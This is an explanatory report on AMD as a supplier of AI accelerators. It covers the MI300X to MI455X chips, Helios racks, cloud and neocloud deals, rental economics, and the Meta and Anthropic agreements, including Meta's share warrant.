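# AMD as a supplier of AI chips to Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and other AI developers

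## AMD's AI accelerators and how they reach developers

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), of Santa Clara, California, designs processors for personal computers, game consoles and data centres. It is also the main seller, besides Nvidia, of general-purpose AI accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for AI models. AMD sells its accelerators under the name Instinct, and its customers as of late 2026 include Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Anthropic. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that data-centre products brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure, which includes EPYC server processors as well as Instinct, was 64% of AMD's revenue, up from 47% a year earlier.

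### What an accelerator does

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for multiplying them with the input text. An ordinary processor (CPU) has at most a few hundred cores, each able to follow its own instructions. An accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same multiplication on different numbers at once. AMD's and Nvidia's accelerators grew out of graphics chips, so people still call them GPUs. They are used for training, which makes a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests.

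Inference needs a lot of memory. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the chip, has to hold both the model's weights and the key-value cache, a working record of every conversation the chip is serving. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters at four bits each take up 500 GB. Two accelerators with 288 GB each can hold them with 76 GB to spare, while two with 432 GB each leave 364 GB, nearly five times as much room for the cache. Memory speed also matters, because the chip reads weights from memory again for each new piece of text it generates. The hardware site ServeTheHome describes memory bandwidth as one of the major bottlenecks in AI inference.

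Developers program AI accelerators using a layer of compilers, libraries and debugging tools, called CUDA at Nvidia and ROCm at AMD. Common frameworks such as PyTorch hide much of the difference, but the fastest routines are specific to one maker's chips, and developers have to rewrite and tune them for the other's. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *AMD 2.0*, published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put CUDA's outside developers at four million and argued that they are its greatest advantage. New techniques appear on CUDA first, and bugs are found sooner. FlashAttention, a widely used routine that speeds up a central step in language models, was released with CUDA code, and an optimised ROCm version followed several quarters later.

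### Four generations

| Accelerator | Launch | Memory | Nvidia product it competed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | December 2023 | 192 GB | H100 |
| MI325X | October 2024 | 256 GB | B200 |
| MI355X | June 2025 | 288 GB | B200 servers; GB200 NVL72 racks |
| MI455X | July 2026 | 432 GB | Rubin, in Vera Rubin NVL72 racks |

AMD's accelerators usually had plenty of memory but were released at bad times. Patel and colleagues attributed mediocre customer interest in the MI325X to its release alongside Nvidia's next-generation B200. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *AMD Advancing AI*, thought the MI355X could compete with Nvidia's eight-chip servers for running small and medium models. But by then buyers with large models were comparing it with the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which 72 Nvidia chips work as one machine, and AMD had no comparable system.

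The MI455X is the main AI accelerator in the series AMD calls either MI400 or MI450. It has 50% more memory than Nvidia's Rubin, according to StorageReview. It is the first AMD accelerator to come in a rack-scale system, Helios.

### From eight chips to seventy-two

AMD's accelerators up to the MI355X sat in servers of eight, with each chip connected directly to the other seven, which takes 28 connections. Wiring the 72 chips in a Helios rack the same way would take 2,556. Each chip in Helios instead connects to 12 central switches, made by Broadcom, and can reach any other chip in the rack through any one of them. The rack has 18 trays, each with four MI455X accelerators and one EPYC processor. AMD (2026) gives the rack's totals as 31 terabytes of HBM and a peak of 2.9 exaflops (2.9 billion billion operations a second) at four-bit precision.

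Developers link so many chips because many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which contain hundreds of separate blocks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. On one eight-chip server, each chip must store 32 experts per layer. With 64 chips, each stores only four, which frees memory for the key-value cache and lets the system serve more users at once. SemiAnalysis lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the labs that serve their models this way.

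When a model's experts are spread over many chips, text has to travel at layer after layer to the chips that hold the right experts, and the results have to come back before the next step can start. If the links are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Inside a Helios rack, each accelerator can send 14.4 terabits a second. Between racks, it can send 1.6 terabits a second, a ninth as much, in the configuration that Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to choose. With eight-chip servers, spreading a model over 64 chips meant that most of this traffic used the slower kind of link.

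Spreading experts this widely also requires suitable software. The MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to rewrite and test many routines. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues found no working implementation for Helios in the public software they examined. A large developer with its own inference software may well be further along.

### Two routes to a developer

Developers can rent AMD accelerators from a cloud company, or commit to AMD systems for their own models and data centres, which means finding the power, liquid cooling and engineers to run them. Either way, Sanmina and other manufacturers assemble the systems. AMD bought the server maker ZT Systems for $4.9 billion to get engineers who could design racks, then sold ZT's factories to Sanmina for $3 billion, according to The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* (2026).

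| Customer | Announced | Size | Form of deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 accelerators | Cloud that rents them out |
| Meta | Early 2026 | Several gigawatts | Purchase for its own use, with warrants for AMD shares |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | Commitment to deploy Helios for its own models |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | No figure in AMD's launch release | Cloud (Azure), also for Microsoft's AI services |
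| HUMAIN, TensorWave, Vultr, Cirrascale | July 2026 | No figure in AMD's launch release | Smaller clouds and AI infrastructure companies |

The Oracle number comes from TechRadar, and Digital Citizen's *AMD starts sampling MI450 AI GPUs as inference demand grows* described Meta's agreement as "multi gigawatt". The July names come from AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the release that accompanied the Helios launch. The warrant in Meta's row is a right to buy shares at a fixed price once stated conditions are met. The two routes can overlap. For example, Shan and colleagues believe that OpenAI will be the main user of Microsoft's Helios racks.

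### From gigawatts to chips

Buyers and sellers now state large orders as electrical power, in gigawatts, and leave out the number of chips. To convert, divide the power by what one rack draws and multiply by 72. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* reports that Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, drew up a reference design for Helios around racks of 246 kilowatts. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so:

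1,000,000 ÷ 246 ≈ 4,065 racks, and 4,065 × 72 ≈ 293,000 accelerators.

This estimate could be too low or too high. ABI Research describes the design as supporting racks of "up to" 246 kilowatts, and if the racks draw less, a gigawatt could power more chips. But a site also uses power for cooling, storage and networking. If those took a fifth of the gigawatt, the rest could power about 234,000 accelerators. A range of roughly 230,000 to 300,000 per gigawatt seems reasonable.

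On that basis, Anthropic's 2 gigawatts would come to between 460,000 and 600,000 accelerators. Oracle's 50,000 would fill just under 700 racks and draw about 170 megawatts, much less than the gigawatt deals. OpenAI's agreement with AMD, at up to 6 gigawatts, is far larger than both. The conversion works badly for Meta because, Shan and colleagues report, most of its order is for a custom chip with half the compute dies and half the memory stacks of the standard part. A gigawatt of those would probably contain more chips, each less capable.

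### What AMD has delivered

Since February 2026, people have disputed how fast AMD can deliver on orders measured in gigawatts. That month SemiAnalysis forecast that AMD would produce only engineering samples and low volumes of Helios in the second half of the year, and that manufacturing delays would push mass production and the first "production tokens" (output for real use) to the second quarter of 2027. Anush Elangovan, who runs AMD's software development, replied that the assessment was wrong and that Helios was "On target for 2H 2026", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. Forrest Norrod, head of AMD's data-centre business, denied rumours of overheating and told investors that AMD was "highly confident of ramping Helios in high volume" before the end of the year. The Next Platform doubted that there was a delay, because AMD would have had to disclose any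 it knew about when it reported its quarterly results on 3 February.

Both sides expected some Helios systems in the second half of 2026, but they disagreed about how many.

In July AMD said the racks were in full production and would ship in the following months, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). Two days after the launch, Shan and colleagues described a slow and troubled production ramp, this time giving engineering reasons. Signals between AMD's chips and the switches weaken in the copper cabling, so each rack needs more than 550 retimers, small chips that clean up a signal and send it on. The trays also contain many loose internal cables, any of which can fail during assembly. Nvidia had trouble with the same kind of cable in its earlier racks and removed it from the compute trays in Vera Rubin, too late for AMD to copy the change.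 The SemiAnalysis team expected Vera Rubin to be serving models at scale before Helios.

AMD chief executive Lisa Su told analysts on 3 November that the company had begun shipping the MI455X in volume during the third quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online. Kovar quotes her as saying that customers were running their latest models on the racks. She expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro began to ship systems.

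"In volume" referred to the accelerators, while the racks were described as "first" racks. A chip that has left the factory still has to be installed in a rack, tested and powered before a developer can use it. Su called production of the MI450 series and Helios still early, according to the Chinese translation of the call in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). For Meta, "online" may mean little more than a trial, because the Korean reporter 박 (2026), citing Reuters, wrote the next day in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* that Meta was testing early systems. Anthropic, another of the five, expects to start deploying its first full gigawatt only in the first half of 2027.

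AMD's revenue forecast allows a rough estimate of the growth in Helios shipments. The company expects about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, $3.6 billion more than in the third. TechRadar put the price of a Helios rack at around $3 million. If all the extra revenue came from racks at that price, AMD would ship about 1,200 more racks than in the third quarter, or about 0.3 gigawatts. Server processors will account for part of the increase, and falling sales of older accelerators could hide some Helios growth, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but the estimate is still far below the gigawatts on order.

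AMD has therefore kept its promise to ship in 2026, and SemiAnalysis looks too pessimistic about when customers would first run real models on Helios. Norrod's "high volume" remains unproven. The newest report suggests that some racks have yet to ship. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* (2026) described HPE as "slated" to ship, with a launch scheduled for 2026.

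AMD forecasts revenue growth of more than 80% for 2027, with data-centre products making up over 80% of the total. An analyst on the November call put that year's planned deployments of AMD systems at roughly 3 gigawatts, which would be about 700,000 to 900,000 accelerators. Su did not give that number but said AMD knew which data centres the chips were going to. AMD plans to launch its next generation, the MI500 series, in 2027. Shan and colleagues expect it to link 256 accelerators across three racks.

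Component supply may limit AMD's accelerator shipments more than orders do. AMD's management said in November that demand exceeded supply and that it was working with suppliers to get more wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Eastmoney. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that two weeks later AMD added a second accelerator for Helios, the MI450X, which has less memory than the MI455X but keeps the rack's throughput. The MI450X could let AMD build more racks from a limited supply of memory, but it would give up some of the memory capacity that sets the MI455X apart from Nvidia's Rubin.

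## Clouds that rent out AMD accelerators: Microsoft, Oracle and smaller firms

A cloud company buys AMD accelerators from AMD or a server maker, installs them in a data centre, and rents them to developers by the hour or on contracts that can last for years. Some customers instead pay for access to a model that the company runs on the chips. Because the company pays for the hardware up front, it normally bears the loss when an accelerator stands idle, as loan payments and rent on the building continue while the chip gets older. A developer shares that risk only if it commits to a long contract.

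If customers don't rent all of Microsoft's accelerators, the company can run its own products on the rest. Oracle has large commitments from AI developers, including OpenAI. Neoclouds, whose main business is renting out accelerators, have less protection if their chips go unrented, and AMD has taken on part of that risk.

### Microsoft's break with AMD and its return

In May 2024 Microsoft's cloud, Azure, became the first to make the MI300X generally available, according to Charest (2024), in *Introducing the new Azure AI infrastructure VM series ND MI300X v5*. Customers rented eight chips at a time, with a combined 1.5 TB of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 640 GB in a server with eight Nvidia H100s. Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, gave the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with about 670 billion parameters. At eight bits per parameter,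 it is too large for one H100 server but takes up less than half the memory of an MI300X server.

Microsoft connected these machines using Nvidia's equipment for InfiniBand, a fast type of network, so a developer who chose AMD on Azure still depended on Nvidia for the network. Each accelerator had its own 400-gigabit-per-second link, which gave each machine a total of 3.2 terabits per second.

Microsoft built the machines mainly for its own AI services. Charest wrote that Microsoft had already optimised OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for them, and quoted a Microsoft vice president who was pleased with how they performed for Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Teams and other Office programs. AMD (2024) said Microsoft was also using the MI300X to serve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was one of the first outside customers and took a month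 to move its software to the machines.

Other outside developers may have found the machines hard to get. Microsoft offered them in two regions, Canada Central and Sweden Central. In comments on Charest's post, two readers quoted replies from Azure support that turned down their requests, one for each region, because of high demand. One commenter recommended the neocloud TensorWave instead. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with Microsoft having designed the product first for its own use.

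Microsoft then bought few or none of AMD's next two generations. Shan and colleagues report that it dropped AMD after the MI300X because the chip's Samsung memory was unreliable and AMD's software was poor, and that it skipped both the MI325X and the MI355X. The explanation about Samsung memory comes from SemiAnalysis, not Microsoft. Shan and colleagues date the decision to 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Azure opening its MI300X machines to customers in May 2024. In an earlier SemiAnalysis article, from June 2025, Chen and colleagues wrote that Microsoft was ordering the MI355X in low volumes and was the only large cloud company holding back.

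Microsoft's own engineers kept using the MI300X, however. *Accelerating DeepSeek Inference with AMD MI300* (lupickup, 2025), posted by a Microsoft employee in April 2025, describes how the company served DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on it. The team started with a single machine, whose performance was comparable to that of Nvidia's H200. After the team added faster routines from AMD and Microsoft's Bing group, performance exceeded the H200's. In some regions, including East US and Germany Central, Microsoft could also get MI300Xs more easily than high-end Nvidia chips, so it could add DeepSeek capacity without waiting. It planned to run one of its own MAI models on the same pool of chips.

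A month later, SemiAnalysis got the opposite result. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the H200 served DeepSeek-V3 better than the MI300X for chat, reasoning and summarising at every response time measured. The two groups used different lengths of text, but their results most likely differed because of software. SemiAnalysis tested publicly available software, while some of Microsoft's routines were not yet public. The MI300X could apparently compete with the H200 if a company had engineers to tune it, as Microsoft did, but most renters lacked such engineers.

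Microsoft got good results only after a lot of work, which makes SemiAnalysis's complaint about software easier to believe but also shows that the problem was fixable. Improving the chips Microsoft already owned is also consistent with ordering few new ones.

In July 2026 AMD (2026) announced that Microsoft would deploy Helios racks "at scale" on Azure to run frontier models for Microsoft, its AI customers and Azure's AI services. Microsoft calls the new product ND MI455X v7 and intends it for reasoning, search and AI agents. Neither company disclosed how many racks Microsoft would deploy or when customers could start renting them. Both companies describe Azure's Helios machines as designed for inference, although AMD's announcement also mentions training. Helios includes AMD's own Pensando networking chips, so Microsoft no longer needs Nvidia's network cards to connect AMD accelerators.

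If OpenAI becomes the main user of these racks, Microsoft will have a large customer and little risk of idle chips. But Microsoft's return to AMD may then add less capacity for other developers than the announcement suggests.

### Oracle's 50,000 accelerators

Oracle has been a steadier customer. It began renting out the MI300X in 2024 and later made the MI355X generally available, according to AMD. In June 2025 Chen and colleagues reported that Oracle planned to deploy 30,000 MI355Xs. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips alone would draw 42 megawatts.

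In October 2025 AMD (2025) and Oracle announced Oracle's next order, an initial deployment of 50,000 MI450-series accelerators that would start in the third quarter of 2026 and expand in 2027 and beyond. The roughly 694 Helios racks would draw about 171 megawatts, and the whole site would draw 213 megawatts if cooling, storage and networking took a fifth of its power. At around $3 million each, the racks would cost Oracle about $2.1 billion. They would hold two and a half times as much high-bandwidth memory as the 30,000 MI355Xs.

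AMD and Oracle described the system as a publicly available "supercluster", so in principle any Oracle customer could rent part of it. OpenAI is the obvious candidate for a large share, but the evidence is circumstantial. ETCentric's *Oracle Cloud Orders 50,000 New AMD Instinct MI450 AI GPUs* (2025) linked Oracle's need to add data centres quickly with the huge commitments it made to OpenAI that year. OpenAI also has its own agreement with AMD. When Oracle announced the order, however, Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Oracle partner to deploy 50,000 MI450 Instinct GPUs* reported that it was unclear whether the chips were part of either deal.

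This uncertainty makes it risky to add up AMD's announced orders. If OpenAI rents Oracle's accelerators, they may count towards both Oracle's 50,000 and OpenAI's 6 gigawatts. The same could be true of Azure's racks.

Oracle probably had only a small part of its planned 50,000 accelerators running in early December 2026. It seems to have started roughly on time, since its first Helios racks were online by early November. Su did not say how many in the remarks that Kovar reported, and the 2025 plan had a start date but no date for reaching 50,000. If AMD ships about 1,200 more racks in the fourth quarter than in the third, as its revenue forecast suggests, Oracle's 694 racks would take more than half of the increase, and other large customers were also waiting for racks.

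### Neoclouds and the risks AMD takes back

Until 2025, only a handful of neoclouds rented out AMD accelerators, while more than a hundred rented out Nvidia's. A neocloud that bought AMD chips risked finding no customers for them, and AMD did little to reduce that risk. In June 2025 Chen and colleagues reported that AMD had begun offering to rent back a significant share of the accelerators it sold, on long contracts, for its own software developers. They listed Amazon's AWS, Oracle, DigitalOcean, Vultr, TensorWave and Crusoe among the companies with such deals. Nvidia also rents its own chips from clouds, including Azure and CoreWeave.

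AMD made some neoclouds a stronger offer, promising to rent whatever capacity they could not sell. Suppose a neocloud owns 1,000 MI300Xs, charges $2 an hour for each, and finds customers for 60% of the hours. It earns $10.5 million a year, $7 million less than if customers rented every hour. If AMD rents the idle hours at $1.50, the neocloud earns another $5.3 million and the shortfall shrinks to about $1.8 million. Chen and colleagues estimated that AMD was paying $1.50 an hour for about 4,000 MI300Xs in early 2025, or $13 million a quarter.

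The June article pointed out that, with that kind of protection, a neocloud might take less risk with AMD chips than with Nvidia chips rented out on short contracts. Sales to neoclouds partly reflect AMD's own demand, however, which makes them a weaker measure of its success. A chip that AMD sells and then rents back counts as revenue, but it doesn't show that an outside developer wanted it.

Fintool's *AMD Borrows Nvidia's AI Playbook With $300M Crusoe Loan Guarantee* (February 2026) reported that AMD had also agreed to guarantee a $300 million loan to Crusoe, arranged by Goldman Sachs. Crusoe would use the money to buy Instinct accelerators for a data centre in Ohio, with the chips as collateral. The loan is about a seventh of the estimated cost of Oracle's first 694 racks. Fintool's AI agent wrote the article, so it is weaker evidence than a company filing.

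The evidence for guarantees on buildings is firmer. In its filing for the quarter that ended on 27 June 2026, AMD said it had guaranteed data-centre leases for some of its commercial partners, for up to 15 years. If a partner stops paying rent, AMD typically has to pay. It could owe at most $4.1 billion, and that maximum shrinks as the partners pay their rent. AMD may get warrants in exchange for some of the guarantees. The maximum is a little less than twice AMD's profit for that quarter, so AMD could survive even if every partner defaulted at once, which is unlikely.

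The cost of renting capacity back is harder to determine. AMD had $30.3 billion of unconditional commitments at the end of June, with $17.4 billion due in the second half of 2026. That total covers several years of cloud rental, but also wafers, components and software licences, so it is only an upper limit on the rental cost. AMD expects to use the cloud capacity itself or pass it on to others. It is also leasing more data-centre space directly. After the quarter ended, it signed leases worth $9.5 billion that start in 2027 and 2028 and run for up to 16 years.

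These risks are likely to materialize together. If demand for AMD accelerators were weak, neoclouds would have idle chips, and AMD would have to rent more of them. Some neoclouds might then default on their loans or leases, when the chips used as collateral would fetch low prices and AMD's new sales would be falling. While demand exceeds supply, as it did in November 2026, the guarantees cost AMD little.

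The rental deals also hurt AMD's software development. When a cloud sells other customers the capacity that AMD has reserved, AMD pays less, but the developers using those machines have to move. In July 2026 Shan and colleagues wrote that AMD relied too much on such temporary clusters and that its engineers complained of being shifted from one cloud to another. AMD's automated tests for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, had just become much less complete because managers had taken machines away from the team. AMD was about to add 2,000 MI355Xs for its developers, with 6,000 more accelerators due later in the year. SemiAnalysis still estimated that AMD's developers had less than a tenth of the capacity that Nvidia's have in stable, long-term clusters.

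AMD listed Helios customers in its second-quarter results but gave no order sizes for the neoclouds among them. AWS was not on the list, although SemiAnalysis had expected it to start renting out AMD accelerators at scale.

SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to rent a meaningful amount of AMD capacity but still rent mostly Nvidia's. Most of the documented uses of AMD chips in clouds, such as Copilot and DeepSeek on Azure, are inference. AMD had demonstrated little training on its chips by mid-2025, when it had just made its first submission to MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark. The submission covered two jobs that each ran on a single server: adapting an existing 70-billion-parameter Llama model and training BERT, a small and much older language model. By November 2026, Su reported that customers were expanding their use of Instinct accelerators for both inference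 and training.

### What it costs to rent an AMD accelerator

AMD's accelerators were expensive to rent because few neoclouds offered them. In the spring of 2025 a one-month contract for an Nvidia H200 cost about $2.50 an hour, according to Chen and colleagues, and an MI300X cost about the same or slightly more. The MI300X did less work in most of their tests. It would have matched the H200's value at about $1.90 an hour for chat and $2.10 to $2.40 for reasoning or summarising. The MI325X would have been competitive at up to $3 an hour for some tasks, but no one offered it on one-month contracts.

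Companies that bought their accelerators paid less to own and run the MI300X and MI325X than the H100 and H200, and for some models and response times they got more performance per dollar from AMD. For anyone renting for less than six months, Nvidia was always the better value. SemiAnalysis saw this as the reason few companies besides the largest clouds and internet firms used AMD. Small developers were likely to rent for short periods, so they missed the savings that made AMD attractive to Microsoft and Meta.

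AMD tried to bring rental prices down in June 2025 by opening its own Developer Cloud, where an MI300X cost $1.99 an hour. Neoclouds were charging about $3 an hour for the same chip without a contract, and Chen and colleagues expected that they would have to cut their prices to around $2. At first the service was hard to use, because new accounts couldn't rent any accelerators until AMD raised their limit, which it was slow to do. The Developer Cloud also put AMD in competition with the neoclouds it was trying to attract, which made its promise to rent their unsold chips more valuable to them.

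The 2025 prices are a poor guide to prices in late 2026. More clouds have AMD accelerators now, which should lower prices, but AMD cannot make enough of them to meet demand, which raises prices. Helios may not help small renters much at first. If OpenAI and a few other large developers take most of the racks at Microsoft and Oracle, few of the new accelerators will be available on short contracts.

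## Meta and Anthropic: buying AMD accelerators for their own models

Meta buys AMD accelerators for its own data centres, so it avoids the rental prices that deter smaller developers. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters. Three months later, at AMD's *Advancing AI 2024 Event* (2024), Kevin Salvadori, a Meta vice president responsible for infrastructure, said of this model that "all Meta live traffic has been served using MI300x exclusively". He attributed this to the chip's large memory and lower total cost of ownership (the cost of buying and running it).

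### Why Llama 405B suited the MI300X

The model's 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at their original precision of two bytes each. A server with eight Nvidia H100s has 640 GB of memory (80 GB per chip), which is too little to hold the model. A server with eight MI300Xs has 1,536 GB (192 GB per chip), which is enough. Developers can compress the parameters to one byte each, usually with a small loss of quality, so that the model fits on either server.

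| Size of the weights | Left over on eight H100s | Left over on eight MI300Xs |
|---|---|---|
| 810 GB (two bytes per parameter) | Does not fit | 726 GB |
| 405 GB (one byte per parameter) | 235 GB | 1,131 GB |

Most of the leftover memory goes to the key-value cache, so with one-byte weights the AMD server has about 4.8 times as much room for users' requests. Oracle's *Serving Llama 3.1 405B model with AMD MI300X GPUs* describes tests of this version on a single eight-chip server.

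To keep two-byte weights on H100s, a company would need two servers exchanging intermediate results over a network. Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies, and its chief technology officer, Dmytro Dzhulgakov, said at the AMD event that staying on one server made things quite a bit simpler. Fireworks offered Llama 3.1 on AMD chips in Oracle's cloud on the day Meta released the model.

Salvadori's statement is good evidence that Meta trusted AMD's chips with a leading model in daily use. But it covers only one model, and he did not say how many requests it received or how many chips it needed. AMD's memory advantage also shrank when Nvidia released the H200, since eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, enough to hold the model's weights at two bytes each.

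Less is public about what Meta has run on AMD chips since. In October 2024 Salvadori said Meta was already working on several training jobs for them. By February 2026 Meta had what AMD called significant deployments of the MI300 and MI350 series. A commentator quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Inside Meta AMD deal* expected AMD hardware to handle live features such as sticker generation and image editing. In November 2026 Su pointed to Muse, Meta's personal agent, which more than 10 million people activated in its first six weeks, according to Eastmoney. She used it mainly to explain demand for server processors and did not say that Muse runs on Instinct.

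### Meta's 6-gigawatt agreement

On 24 February 2026, AMD and Meta announced an agreement to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct accelerators over several generations (AMD, 2026). The first gigawatt uses a custom chip based on the MI450 design, in Helios racks, and shipments are due to begin in the second half of 2026. AMD and Meta developed Helios together through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the purchase as "efficient inference compute" and a step in diversifying Meta's supply.

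Meta is committed to buying only the first gigawatt of AMD chips, and the other five gigawatts are optional. It made this commitment in the eighth amendment to a purchase agreement from May 2023, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Meta can also buy through third parties if the chips are for its sole benefit, so another company may own some of the racks that count towards the total.

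Neither company published a price. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $100 billion. *Story Stocks*, a market commentary from Briefing.com, gave a range of $60 billion to $100 billion over five years, or about $10 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt. According to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Expands Meta AI Deal*, AMD's guidance was "significant double-digit billions" of revenue per gigawatt.

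These figures are consistent with the reported Helios rack price of $3 million. At that price, the roughly 4,065 racks in a gigawatt would cost $12.2 billion, and six gigawatts would cost $73 billion. Meta's custom chip and later generations will have different prices, though. The binding part of the deal is probably worth between $10 billion and $17 billion, much less than the headline figure.

AMD's accounts give little indication of how firm the rest is. At the end of June 2026, AMD reported only $222 million of future revenue under contracts lasting more than a year, far less than a gigawatt of accelerators would bring in. AMD probably treats Meta's purchases as a series of shorter orders, which this figure excludes.

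### The warrant

As part of the agreement AMD gave Meta a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Meta would pay $1.6 million for all of them. It can even avoid that payment by giving up a few shares. If Meta exercises the warrant for Y shares when the market price is A and the exercise price is B, it receives

X = Y × (A − B) ÷ A.

If AMD traded at $600 a share, Meta would receive 159,997,333 shares and give up 2,667, so the shares would be essentially free once Meta had earned them.

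The warrant vests in tranches, so Meta earns the right to the shares in stages. The first tranche vests when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt, and the whole warrant vests only if Meta buys all six. Vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach thresholds that rise to $600 for the last tranche. After a tranche vests, Meta must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can exchange the warrant for shares. Any part that Meta has not earned by 23 February 2031 lapses. AMD can also cancel the unearned part if it ends the purchase agreement early for cause.

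AMD kept the detailed schedules confidential, so outsiders don't know how many shares are in each tranche, what the earlier price thresholds are, or what Meta must do to meet the technical and commercial conditions. Meta gets no votes or dividends until it exercises the warrant. After that it can sell the shares, subject to securities law and some limits in the agreement.

Fortune's *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion* (2026) described the warrant as an option for a 10% stake. The warrant covers 160 million shares, which is 9.8% of the 1,632 million AMD had in July 2026. But exercising it creates new shares, so Meta would own 8.9% of the enlarged company. OpenAI has a warrant of the same size. If both companies exercised in full, each would own 8.2%, and AMD's other shareholders would own about 84%.

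### In what sense the warrant is a rebate

If Meta earned all 160 million shares and AMD traded at $600, the warrant would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the six gigawatts. That is about as much as the highest estimates of what Meta would pay for the chips, and more than the lower estimates.

This is a high estimate for planning, though the warrant would be worth more if AMD rose above $600. AMD's market value was $320 billion just before the announcement, according to *Meta could end up owning 10% of AMD in new chip deal*, a February 2026 news article. That is about $196 a share, so the price had to triple to reach the last threshold. At $196, 160 million shares would be worth $31 billion.

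AMD and Meta agreed to treat the warrant for US tax purposes as a "sales discount, allowance, or rebate" on the products. It also works like a rebate economically, because Meta pays for the accelerators in cash and later gets part of the price back in AMD shares, with more back the more it buys. Unlike an ordinary rebate, the warrant costs AMD almost no cash, but it leaves AMD's other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. The rebate is largest if AMD's share price rises a lot, and Meta gets nothing if the price never reaches the first threshold.

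AMD's shareholders could still end up much better off. At $600 a share, the stock they already held in July would be worth $979 billion. It is hard to know how much of such a rise would be due to Meta's orders. If the shares would have reached $600 anyway, the warrant gave Meta an enormous discount that AMD didn't need to offer.

### What Meta has earned so far

AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ended 27 June 2026 shows that no part of Meta's or OpenAI's warrant had vested, so neither company had earned any shares, and that the warrants had not affected AMD's results. AMD planned to record the warrants as liabilities until they met certain conditions for treatment as equity. It would have to keep revaluing these liabilities, so a rise in its share price could reduce its reported profit even if its business had not worsened.

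The accounting for customer warrants began to matter in the third quarter. Eastmoney's account of the November results describes large non-cash adjustments from the warrants, which affected AMD's profit under standard accounting rules but not its cash flow or its "non-GAAP" profit, an adjusted figure that excludes certain items. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, had said in February that she expected the Meta deal to increase non-GAAP earnings per share. She may well be right, but that measure excludes these changes in the warrants' value.

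Su said in February that Meta would get its first tranche of shares in the second half of 2026, when AMD shipped the first gigawatt, but 2027 now looks more likely. Meta was running its first Helios racks by early November, but AMD's revenue forecast implies that quarterly shipments to all its customers combined will grow by only about 0.3 gigawatts. AMD's share price and Meta's own progress must also meet the conditions before Meta earns the shares.

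### A chip for language models or for recommendations?

AMD described Meta's custom chip only as "optimized for Meta's workloads". SemiAnalysis reported that it has half as many memory stacks as the MI455X, which would give it 216 GB if the stacks are the same size. *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a claim that the chip has only 144 GB, a third of the MI455X's memory, and that Meta wants it for recommendation systems. Both accounts can be right if each stack holds a third less than the MI455X's stacks do.

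Recommendation systems choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show each user. They are central to Meta's business, but people reading about a 6-gigawatt AI deal usually think of chatbots and agents instead. A rack of 72 such chips would still have about 10 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a very large language model. But it would have much less room for users' conversations than a standard Helios rack, which has 31 terabytes, and Meta would lose the memory advantage that led it to use AMD for Llama.

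Shilov writes that the 144 GB version is for "select workloads", which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's claim that the custom chip makes up most of the order. Meta may be buying more than one version. Until AMD or Meta publishes the specifications, it would be a mistake to count all 6 gigawatts as capacity for frontier language models.

### Anthropic's 2-gigawatt agreement

On 22 July 2026, AMD and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI450-series accelerators in Helios racks. Anthropic plans to use the standard chip, the MI455X, and will start deploying the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. It was already using AMD's MI355X when it agreed to this larger deployment.

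Tom Brown, co-founder and chief compute officer of Anthropic, said the company would optimise the new capacity for both training and serving Claude. This is a broader use than the inference Zuckerberg described. Brown also said that a range of hardware lets Anthropic match each job to the chips that suit it. The two companies will use Claude to improve AMD's software and to tune programs for Instinct, and AMD will adopt Claude widely among its engineers.

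Anthropic's commitment is harder to assess than Meta's. The announcement contains no price or binding minimum, and it refers to "deploying" the racks without specifying who will own them. At $3 million a rack, 2 gigawatts would cost about $24 billion.

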